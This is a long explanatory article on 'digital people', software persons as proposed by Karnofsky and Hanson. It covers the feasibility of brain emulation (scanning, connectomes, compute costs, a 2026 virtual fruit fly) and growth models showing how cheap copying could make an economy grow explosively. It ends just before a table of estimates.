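# Digital people: copied minds, explosive growth and locked-in societies

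## What a digital person is

A digital person is a hypothetical person who runs as software on a computer, without a biological brain. The usual example is a detailed simulation of one particular human, who lives in simulated surroundings and can do roughly what that human could do. Nobody can build one today. The idea interests economists and philosophers mainly because software has properties that bodies lack, which might let a society of digital people grow far faster than any in history and then stay the same for far longer.

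Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, that a digital person could hold an ordinary office job. A digital person named Ruth, for example, might answer email for an insurance firm. She would sit in a simulated office and type on a simulated keyboard, and her replies would go out over the real internet. The computer would generate the face and voice that clients see and hear when they call her. A plain room with a basic virtual computer would be enough for most remote work. For jobs that need hands, engineers could connect her to a robot.

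To her clients, Ruth is like any colleague they have never met in person, but she differs from a biological employee in three ways that matter to whoever runs the computer.

An employer can copy a digital person exactly, and the copy starts with her memories, her training and her opinion of every client. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that such copies need no upbringing or schooling, so they can start work at once. The copy and the original are identical only at the moment of copying and become less alike as their experiences differ. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes someone who wakes in a hotel room, joins a video call and finds herself on the other end. She is the temporary copy, and the other one would like her to write the first half of a report for work.

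Ruth's speed is adjustable. The speed-up is the number of subjective years that a digital person lives in one calendar year. At a speed-up of 1,000, Ruth completes an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds. Karnofsky mentions factors of thousands or even millions in his main 2021 essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Running slowly is also useful because it takes less computing power, so a temporary copy could finish her task and then retire to a pleasant, slow life.

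Every sight, sound and ache reaches Ruth as a signal from a program, so whoever controls the program decides what she perceives. That person could abolish hunger and make it impossible for inhabitants to punch each other. They could also lock the office door permanently, or return the whole office, including Ruth, to its state last Tuesday.

Karnofsky thinks any technology that could duplicate minds and give extreme control over what they experience would have consequences similar to those of digital people. He doesn't include speed as a requirement. Speed strengthens the effects of copying, but copying and control account for most of the consequences.

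### Two conditions

A chess program has all three properties, but nobody thinks it is a person. Karnofsky adds two conditions in the Cold Takes FAQ. He writes that most of his argument applies to any digital entity that has moral value and human rights, as people do, and that deals with its surroundings with at least the skill and ingenuity of today's people. The first condition concerns moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. If Ruth has moral status, then torturing her is wrong because of what it does to her, whatever the owner of the server thinks.

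It is unsettled whether these conditions define a digital person or only describe one. Contributors to a wiki on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, disagreed about this until one of them wrote to Karnofsky. He replied that his draft had used the two conditions as a definition, and that he had later replaced them with something vaguer for reasons he could no longer remember. The published essay covers people "just like us" and also entities quite unlike us that still count as "descendants" of humanity. One contributor objected that this is too broad, since a digital person could write a one-line program that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, and that program would be a descendant of a sort. Another preferred the loose wording, arguing that if the definition included moral standing, a sceptical reader would suspect the author of assuming a conclusion without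 arguing for it.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the strict definition is useful because it separates ability from moral standing, which lets us check which of the two each predicted consequence depends on. Faster economic growth requires only ability, but a badly run server full of digital people would be a catastrophe for them only if they had moral standing.

### Neighbouring cases

Several other things, real and imaginary, share some of Ruth's features.

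| | Exact copying and adjustable speed | Controllable environment | Ability at least equal to today's people | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation of a human | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is faithful | Karnofsky assumes it; some philosophers would deny it |
| Human wearing a virtual-reality headset | No | In part, until the headset comes off | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that imitates a person | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed by the imitation | Doubtful |
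| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on the system | Unknown |

A brain emulation, or mind upload, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separate emulation from simulation: a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They put this formally. Let a system have state x(t), which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I and produces outputs O through a function g:

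x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F also equals f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Probably no system could meet this strict test for a real brain, because the brain's dynamics are likely to be chaotic and tiny differences in the starting state would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of Ruth would then have to send an email that the biological Ruth might have sent, but not necessarily the exact one she would have sent.

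Sandberg and Bostrom also list levels of success, and the top ones correspond to Karnofsky's two conditions. An "individual brain emulation" behaves more like one particular brain than like any other. They place three achievements beyond that: filling a human social role such as a job, having subjective experience of the same kind as the original, and being a continuation of the original person. Filling a job tests ability, and most people would look for subjective experience before granting moral standing. Sandberg and Bostrom set all three aside as poorly understood and say it is not obvious how the three relate to one another. So an emulation could conceivably do Ruth's job perfectly and still not be a digital person.

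There could also be digital people who are not emulations. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, two digital people marry and have a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs rather than a copy of a scanned brain. He thinks digital people might differ a good deal from today's humans almost as soon as they become possible.

A human wearing a virtual reality headset is the easiest case to distinguish from a digital person. The heroes of the film *The Matrix* live in an entirely simulated world, but each has a biological brain in a physical body, so nobody can duplicate them or run them at a thousand times normal speed. The Cold Takes FAQ describes the villains, the "agents", as closer to digital people. They are pure software, and one of them copies himself extensively.

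A chatbot trained on Ruth's old email is harder to classify. It may write a convincing reply to a client, but its internal workings need not resemble hers. Sandberg and Bostrom think even a richer record of her life would not close that gap. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, spread over a table of possible connections with about 10^22 entries. A recording of what a person sees, hears and does over a whole lifetime comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, without counting the information needed to locate the synapses, so a great many different brains would fit the same recording. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could recover Ruth's own mind from her records, but it is little evidence about whether an imitation could do her job well enough.

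Karnofsky's analogy somewhat blurs this distinction. He starts with the footballer Jerry Rice as he appears in the 1997 video game *Madden NFL 98*, a crude figure who runs and drops the ball roughly as Rice would. He then imagines designers improving the figure until it jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would, and he concludes that it would have a mind that works just like Rice's. By Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, that conclusion also requires the figure's behaviour to have the same causes as Rice's.

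An AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, is not modelled on a particular human. It might handle Ruth's inbox as well as she does, but it is not a copy of someone who plainly matters, so that reason for giving it moral weight doesn't apply. Whether deleting it wrongs anyone is an open question. In a footnote to the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky considers a future in which no single being meets both of his conditions: very capable AI systems without moral value exist beside digital beings that have experiences but few skills. He thinks most of his claims would still hold, and that one could treat a "team" of the two kinds as a digital person. That seems right for his claims about growth but less so for those about rights, because the team members who could suffer would not be the ones doing the work, so they would have no labour to withhold.

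### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which describes synthetic parts taking over from brain cells without any break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds and gives them new bodies. Sandberg and Bostrom name a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle as the first careful analysis of the idea, and Hanson's 1994 essay as the first look at the economics of copyable minds.

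Hanson imagined that computers would match the brain's raw power before anyone knew how to write software with human-level intelligence. Neuroscientists might meanwhile learn to model small parts of the brain, such as synapses and cells, without understanding how the whole is organised. They could then copy a brain onto a computer much as programmers "port" an old program to a new machine, which requires knowing the program's language but not how the program works. Hanson expected the population of these copies, called uploads, to explode once this was possible. He also expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise.

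The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, covered the engineering and left out social effects and philosophy. Hanson returned to the social effects in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He describes a brain emulation, or "em", as "psychologically quite human" and thinks ems are probably feasible within about a hundred years and could displace humans in most jobs. The book goes into details such as job training, city sizes and cooling infrastructure. In Hanson's summary, one trained em is copied a million times and the world economy may double every few weeks.

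Karnofsky published his essay and the FAQ on July 27, 2021, as part of Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the claim that this century could shape the very long-run future. He says that *The Age of Em* inspired much of the essay. According to his footnotes, he took from it the size of possible speed-ups, the scheduling of teams by running some members faster than others, and the retirement of temporary copies at slow speed. But he found the book "overly specific" in many places and did not expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one it describes. His own essay covers only what follows from copying, speed and control, and does not forecast wages or cities.

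Hanson and Karnofsky also put AI and uploads in nearly opposite orders. In his 1994 scenario, Hanson supposes that AI is hard and that uploads arrive first. Karnofsky writes in his Cold Takes FAQ that neuroscience by itself does not seem anywhere near mind uploading, and that digital people might come within decades mainly because advanced AI could speed up research of every kind.

Hanson and Karnofsky also use the word "people" differently. Karnofsky makes a philosophical claim by using it. In a reply that Bryan Caplan posted on Econlib (2016), Hanson said that he makes no such claim, and that he uses the usual words for people because a book full of phrases like "machines that act like humans" would be unreadable.

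### The argument in five premises

Karnofsky's case has the form of a chain of conditional claims.

1. It is possible for a person to run as software, with at least human ability and with moral standing.
2. If so, and if copies are cheap, copying restores a growth loop: more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more people. Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, holds that the loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.
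3. If digital people can also run faster than biological humans, speed strengthens the loop.
4. If someone fully controls a virtual environment, that controller can remove ordinary causes of social change, such as ageing, death, scarcity and the overthrow of rulers.
5. If all this holds, early choices about who controls the environments and what rights the inhabitants have could last for an extremely long time.

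The conclusion about locked-in societies depends more on control of virtual environments than on explosive growth. A digital community could be stable without rapid growth. For example, one server could hold a small, unchanging town while the economy outside grew at 2 percent a year. Growth matters to the conclusion because it would make digital people numerous enough for their arrangements to decide everyone's future. Together with space settlement, it could also put a server light-years away from anybody who wanted to interfere with it. Refuting the growth claims would therefore make the conclusion much less far-reaching but would not eliminate it. Showing that nobody can keep full control of a virtual environment would do more damage to the conclusion, while leaving the growth claims intact.

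Most of the argument is empirical. The cost of copying, running speeds and server security are questions for economics and engineering, and how long a regime could last is partly a question for political science. The first premise is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an emulation able to hold a human job requires some factual assumptions, such as that a computer can calculate whatever brain activity matters to behaviour, but no strong metaphysical ones. An emulation with experiences also requires the philosophical assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Karnofsky would bet that digital people will eventually be possible. He is less sure of the last part of the argument, and in a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of long-lasting societies "pretty hand-wavy".

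In his 2021 essay, Karnofsky sets the philosophical question aside and assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, so that he can discuss the consequences. By "have" he must mean that they are entitled to those rights, because he also describes worlds in which nobody enforces them and the owner of a server can run, copy and abuse anyone on it.

In the Cold Takes FAQ, he gives his reasons for the assumption and considers what would change if it were false. Unconscious duplicates of humans would be just as productive. They would believe they were conscious, like the people they were copied from, and could still spread through space and set up lasting communities to protect what they valued. Their own lives would not count morally, which would lower the stakes considerably, but biological humans would still have to live under whatever arrangements the duplicates made.

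## Whether a human mind could run on a computer

The argument's first premise needs at least one way to get a person into software, and the most studied way is to copy an existing brain. This takes five steps: preserving and scanning the brain, tracing its wiring, working out how each cell and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) behaves, running the resulting model, and giving it a body and surroundings. No team has yet done all five faithfully for any animal, not even *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. Part of the reason is that few people are trying. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

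### Scanning a brain

With current methods, a scan detailed enough for emulation destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Teams have done this for the whole brain of a fruit fly, about 0.04 cubic millimetres in volume. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Another team has imaged a sample of about the same size from a human brain, less than a millionth of the whole.

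Imaging a larger brain mostly takes more microscopes and more time. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, estimates that a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. The memo's figures are rough, and djbinder worked on them with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices.

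Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells it to 16 to 24 times its original size, after which ordinary light microscopes can pick out single synapses. Researchers can also use antibodies to label particular receptors, the molecules that receive chemical signals, which electron microscopy hardly distinguishes. Fast enough optics exist, but nobody has combined them with this method at the required resolution. djbinder estimates that if someone did, scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Finishing within a year would take 16,000 microscopes, but manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable ones annually.

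### Tracing the wiring

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A British group published the first one, for the roundworm, in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed images. Zanichelli and colleagues put its cost at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

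The fruit fly's brain is the largest mapped in full so far. Researchers have complete, checked maps of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, and of a male's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. Checking the map of the female brain took 33 person-years.

Mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled. Experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. The Wellcome Trust expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion, many times more than imaging it. The newest AI tools make at most a tenth as many important errors as earlier ones, so that estimate may already be out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues think this lowers the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

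### Why wiring alone does not fix behaviour

Biologists have had the worm's wiring for four decades and still cannot reproduce the worm. One of the simplest models of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, helps explain why. The neuron has a voltage V, which drifts back towards a resting level V₀ and moves when signals arrive from other neurons:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here sⱼ(t) is the signal from neuron j, wⱼ is the strength of that connection, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse and V resets. A connectome lists the neurons j that connect to this one and how many synapses each connection has. It doesn't directly give τ, the threshold or the strengths, or even whether a connection excites the neuron (positive wⱼ) or inhibits it (negative wⱼ). For example, two neurons that excite each other have the same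 wiring diagram as two that inhibit each other, but in the first pair one pulse may start activity that keeps itself going, while in the second whichever neuron fires first tends to silence the other.

Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect cells with which they share no synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on worm neurons with light and measured how activity passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signalling outside the synapses often made the activity differ from predictions based on the anatomy.

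Results from the fly are more encouraging for people who hope to rely on wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons with the equation above. They set each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain, and used the neuron's chemical transmitter to infer whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. After they tuned the constant on a known feeding circuit, the model agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental tests, which is impressive for one fitted number. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, where a particular sensation leads fairly directly to a particular movement. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, and the model leaves out most of the chemistry that makes a hungry fly behave differently from a full one.

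Most existing brain models cannot learn because they hold the connections between neurons fixed. According to djbinder, existing equations describe fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds and seconds, but nobody understands how their connections change over hours and days well enough to simulate it reliably. A copy of Ruth, the insurance clerk, with fixed connections might read an email and begin a sensible reply, but she would form no lasting memory of the client. An emulation that could keep a job would also need the rules for how connections change. Small changes to these rules appear to matter, since antidepressants, lost sleep and even a variant of a single gene can affect learning, mood or thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble Ruth on long-term medication.

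The rules are hard to measure because the methods that resolve synapses throughout a brain destroy it, so researchers cannot use them to watch the same synapses over a week. Recording activity in living brains is easier, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1 percent of a mouse's. These recordings are usually too slow to catch individual pulses.

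Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose that researchers instead learn from small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then infer the behaviour of human cells from a scan. This approach has some support from Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Inferring everything else the equation needs, let alone the rules for learning, remains an unsolved problem.

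### Computing power per mind

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human mind on a computer would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on how finely the model must represent the brain.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to match what the brain can do, whether or not the software works the way the brain does. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second is enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. A cluster that does 10^21 operations a second could run a million minds if the lower figure is right, but only one if the higher figure is.

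Such a cluster is large but plausible. xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, can in theory do just over 10^20 operations a second, so the example needs about ten times as many chips, or about a million. A forecast that djbinder uses puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the example would need about 2.5 percent of that stock.

Those chips would run far fewer than a million emulations, because an emulation has to follow the brain's own workings. djbinder uses one of the more detailed models from the 2025 report, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, and gets 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second for one emulation. The chips' advertised speed also overstates what they can do here, because most of it comes from circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, which are no use for simulating neurons. Each chip can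 do about 6.7 × 10^13 useful operations a second, so one mind would need around 200,000 chips.

Programmers could avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse, even idle ones. djbinder estimates that this state takes up 3–5 petabytes and would require 10,000–40,000 chips. The lower chip counts seem to assume some compression, since the full state would fill about 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

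| Estimate | Needed for one mind | Minds on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's lower figure | 10^15 operations a second | 1,000,000 |
| djbinder, updating synapses only when signals arrive | 10,000–40,000 chips | 25–100 |
| djbinder, updating every synapse at every step | About 200,000 chips | 5 |
| Carlsmith's higher figure | 10^21 operations a second | 1 |

Communication between chips is another limit. In the largest simulation so far, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, and one second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Over a decade, processing speed would grow about 240-fold and link speed about fivefold. Forecasts that count only operations per second will therefore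 tend to be too optimistic about emulation.

The growth argument depends on copies being cheap. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. djbinder compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior office worker. The cost of running an emulation at human speed would have to fall 200-fold before an employer saved money by copying that worker. Going by Carlsmith's lower figure, software that is much cheaper to run may exist, but nobody knows how to turn a scanned brain into such software while keeping the person intact.

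### The virtual fly of 2026

A brain needs input and output to be of much use, so the last step is to give it a body. Karnofsky's plain virtual office may be enough for remote work. Others argue that hormones and metabolism shape a person's moods and drives, and that motor skills depend on the limbs a person learned them with. However, people who lose limbs or receive artificial cochleas remain themselves. Limbs seem unimportant for office work, but hormones are harder to dismiss because they act on the brain itself.

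Researchers have already simulated the bodies of simple animals. One worm model, BAAIWorm, connects 136 neurons to a body with 96 muscles and wriggles in a realistic zigzag. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

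Eon Systems then explained the details in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's 2024 model, and Shiu now works for Eon. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Those few neurons steer separate controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the movement. The team also added a model of the visual system, but describes its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

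Critics objected that the controllers produce most of the behavior. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes brain emulation, compares the connectome to a switch that sets off ready-made routines. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team got a virtual fly to walk by connecting its body to a simulation of the worm's connectome and training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who suspects that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were attached to the body the way Eon did it.

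The two systems differ slightly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to join the parts, whereas Eon describes imitation training and hand-set links. The criticism is still right about walking. If a worm's connectome can produce it too, walking is no evidence for the brain model. The fly's choice of when to groom or eat is slightly better evidence, because those signals pass through the connectome, but Shiu had already tested those circuits without a body. Shiu agrees that the fly is "not a full blown copy". The Carboncopies Foundation recommends a better test, which would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

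### Whether AI would shorten the road

In the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky expects the hard part to be observing the brain and working out which details matter. He guesses that even 2021 computers could run the resulting emulation, which looks optimistic given the memory figures above. His suggestion that digital people could come within decades depends on AI speeding up brain research. Other forecasts rely less on AI. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation was possible before mid-century if technology trends and funding continued. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away".

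AI can only remove delays caused by a shortage of intellectual work. Tracing neurons is the clearest example, and AI has already made it much cheaper. Designing microscopes, writing faster simulations and building virtual bodies are also mostly intellectual work. Other steps take time however clever the researchers are. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they learn. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one whole mouse before scanning a person, because they cannot go back and label a molecule they missed.

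djbinder adds up these physical delays on the assumption that superintelligent AI has removed all the others. The total is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, and more realistically over a year. This supports Karnofsky, since a year or two is still far shorter than a few decades. It also means that emulation would probably arrive after AI able to do most of the research itself. Money could shorten the road without AI, given how few people work on the problem, but djbinder doubts that anyone will spend enough.

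The least certain part of the estimate is the rules for learning, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find them. At djbinder's prices, a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Ten billion would cost $0.5–1 trillion and require 600,000 microscopes. Simulating the molecules in a synapse could replace some of the experiments, but it currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. If finding the rules takes billions of measurements, Karnofsky's shortcut depends on AI making those simulations far cheaper or finding the rules with less data.

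## How copying people could speed up economic growth

The next premise is that if engineers overcome these obstacles and can copy a working mind at a modest price, copying alone could make the economy grow explosively, even if the copies think at ordinary human speed. To isolate the effect of copying, Karnofsky imagines a machine that makes biological copies of people, with no computers involved.

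### The Duplicator

Karnofsky borrows the Duplicator, a machine that turns one person into two identical people, from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The copy is an adult with all the original's memories and skills, whereas an ordinary clone would start as a baby with the same genes. The Duplicator can also recreate someone as they were on an earlier date. Karnofsky assumes that it can make any number of copies, each at a noticeable cost.

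Some of the benefits would be immediate. Many organisations depend on a few people who are hard to replace, and they employ others mainly to save those people's time. With a Duplicator, copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would make. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and others could take up physics or computer science.

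These gains might be large, but they would eventually run out. Once a company has enough copies of its best manager, another one adds little. For growth to keep speeding up, the gains have to be used to produce further gains.

### The loop and how it broke

More people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. This loop can accelerate because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If Ruth, the insurance clerk, finds a quicker way to sort claims, every clerk in the world can adopt it.

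*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a small example to show how growth speeds up when an economy can invest in all its inputs, including labour. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If everything except technology doubles, output doubles, as if someone had built a second economy next to the first. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much as before, so in the next generation it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

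The acceleration requires every important input to increase when output does. Tom Davidson, who like Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy, calls such inputs "accumulable". Machines are accumulable because firms can spend their income on more of them. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson writes that people were accumulable for most of history, since more food allowed the population to grow. From about 1880, however, families in developed countries had fewer children even as incomes rose. After this change, called the demographic transition, extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Income per person in the most advanced economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year.

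Karnofsky and Davidson both think growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition. Another possible reason is that useful ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case more people might not bring the acceleration back. In several growth models Davidson examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they have actually been. This gives some support to the demographic explanation, though the models already assume that more people produce more ideas.

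The Duplicator would restore the loop because copying an adult avoids the years of parents' time and energy needed to raise a child who can work. Firms would hire another clerk much as they buy another machine, whenever they expected her work to be worth more than she cost. A society could still forbid or ration copying, and then the loop would stay broken.

Digital people would need computers instead of food and houses. They would also lack human bodies, so they might be poor substitutes for humans in some physical jobs. Karnofsky thinks this would matter little for growth, because they could probably do everything needed to make more computers, and so more digital people.

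### A worked example

Karnofsky illustrates the loop with an imaginary economy of 100 people who produce 100 units a year. The economy makes one new copy for every 10 units of output. The 100 people also have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 percent a year. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth in output since the previous year | Total output if nobody is copied |
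|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 16.6% | 110 |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 17.8% | 116 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 19.3% | 122 |
| 6 | 170 | 1.35 | 229 | 21.0% | 128 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 33% | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 97% | 198 |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 6,350 | 8.1 billion | 66,000% | 253 |

For the first few years, growth looks like a healthy boom. By year 15, output is nearly doubling every year, and by year 20 the figures are implausibly large. Copying alone would make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, and new ideas alone by 5 percent. Together they make growth accelerate, because more people find ideas faster and the extra output from better ideas pays for more people.

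The table assumes that copies and ideas arrive once a year. If they arrive continuously, two equations describe the same economy. Let L be the number of people and A the output per person, with a prime (') for the rate of change per year:

L' = 0.1AL, A' = 0.0005LA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dL/dA = 200, so the population rises by 200 whenever output per person rises by one unit. Since the economy starts with L = 100 and A = 1, it follows that L = 200A − 100. Putting this into the second equation gives:

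A' = 0.1A² − 0.05A

The squared term makes A reach infinity after 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, years. If L stays at 100 instead, the second equation becomes A' = 0.05A, and the economy grows at 5 percent a year forever.

This example assumes that people spend all their output on copies and consume nothing themselves. If they spent only a fifth of it on copies, growth would still accelerate, but it would reach infinity after about 31 years instead of 14.

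### What infinity means

A real economy can't become infinite, so the equations must stop being accurate before that date. At the start of year 15, after 14 years, output in the continuous equations has already reached infinity, but output in the table is only 6,429, because each new copy doesn't start work until the following year. Roodman makes the same point about growth models in general. In these models, innovations spread around the world instantly, and any delay turns the infinity into a very large number.

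In a famous 1960 forecast, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve assumed that a larger population would always grow faster, but people stopped having enough children for that to continue.

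So an infinity in a model means growth speeds up until something the model omits becomes important. Growth could then slow gently, or something much worse could happen. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

### When harder ideas would stop the acceleration

The worked example makes three generous assumptions: ideas never get harder to find, twice as many people find twice as many ideas, and the economy never runs short of land or anything else it can't make. Karnofsky relaxes the first assumption in one of his illustrations. Two people each have an idea that doubles the food supply, which then feeds eight people. Each of those eight has a weaker idea, which increases the food supply by only half, but together their ideas raise it from 8 units to 205. Weaker ideas can therefore still speed up growth if there are enough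 of them, but growth stops accelerating if ideas weaken too quickly.

A more general version of the two equations gives an answer. The condition derived here and the results in the table below are the author's own calculations.

L' = sAL^(1−g), A' = cL^k A^(1−b)

The constants s and c set the pace, and the other three letters describe the obstacles:

- **g** is the share of fixed factors, such as land, in production. If g is 0.2, doubling the population raises output by only 74 percent, because everyone has less land to work with.
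- **k** is the return to more researchers. If k is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. If people often duplicate each other's research, k is lower.
- **b** is how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a doubling of productivity halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make each year.

Suppose the population doubles. Each person now has half as much land, so productivity must rise by a factor of 2^g just to keep the population growing at its old percentage rate. At that higher productivity, ideas are harder to find by a factor of 2^(bg). The doubled population, meanwhile, does 2^k times as much effective research. Productivity therefore grows faster than before only if 2^k is greater than 2^(bg), which means:

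k > b × g

The same result follows from the growth rates. Let n be the percentage growth rate of the population and a that of productivity. Then n rises when a is greater than gn, and a rises when kn is greater than ba. Both rise only when the ratio a/n is between g and k/b, which requires k to be greater than bg. In that case the ratio eventually moves into this range, whatever its starting value, and growth keeps accelerating. If k is less than bg, growth eventually slows. If k equals bg, the economy settles at a constant growth rate.

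Values for b come from research on how much effort continued progress takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research productivity across the American economy fell by 5.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, halving about every 13 years. They compared that decline with productivity growth of about 1.5 percent a year and estimated b at 3.4. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) adjusted research spending for wages in two other ways and got 2.5 and 2.6.

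The next table uses the highest and lowest of these estimates, with k set to 1. The dates are based on the starting numbers from the worked example, with s chosen so that the rate in the first year is still ten copies a year.

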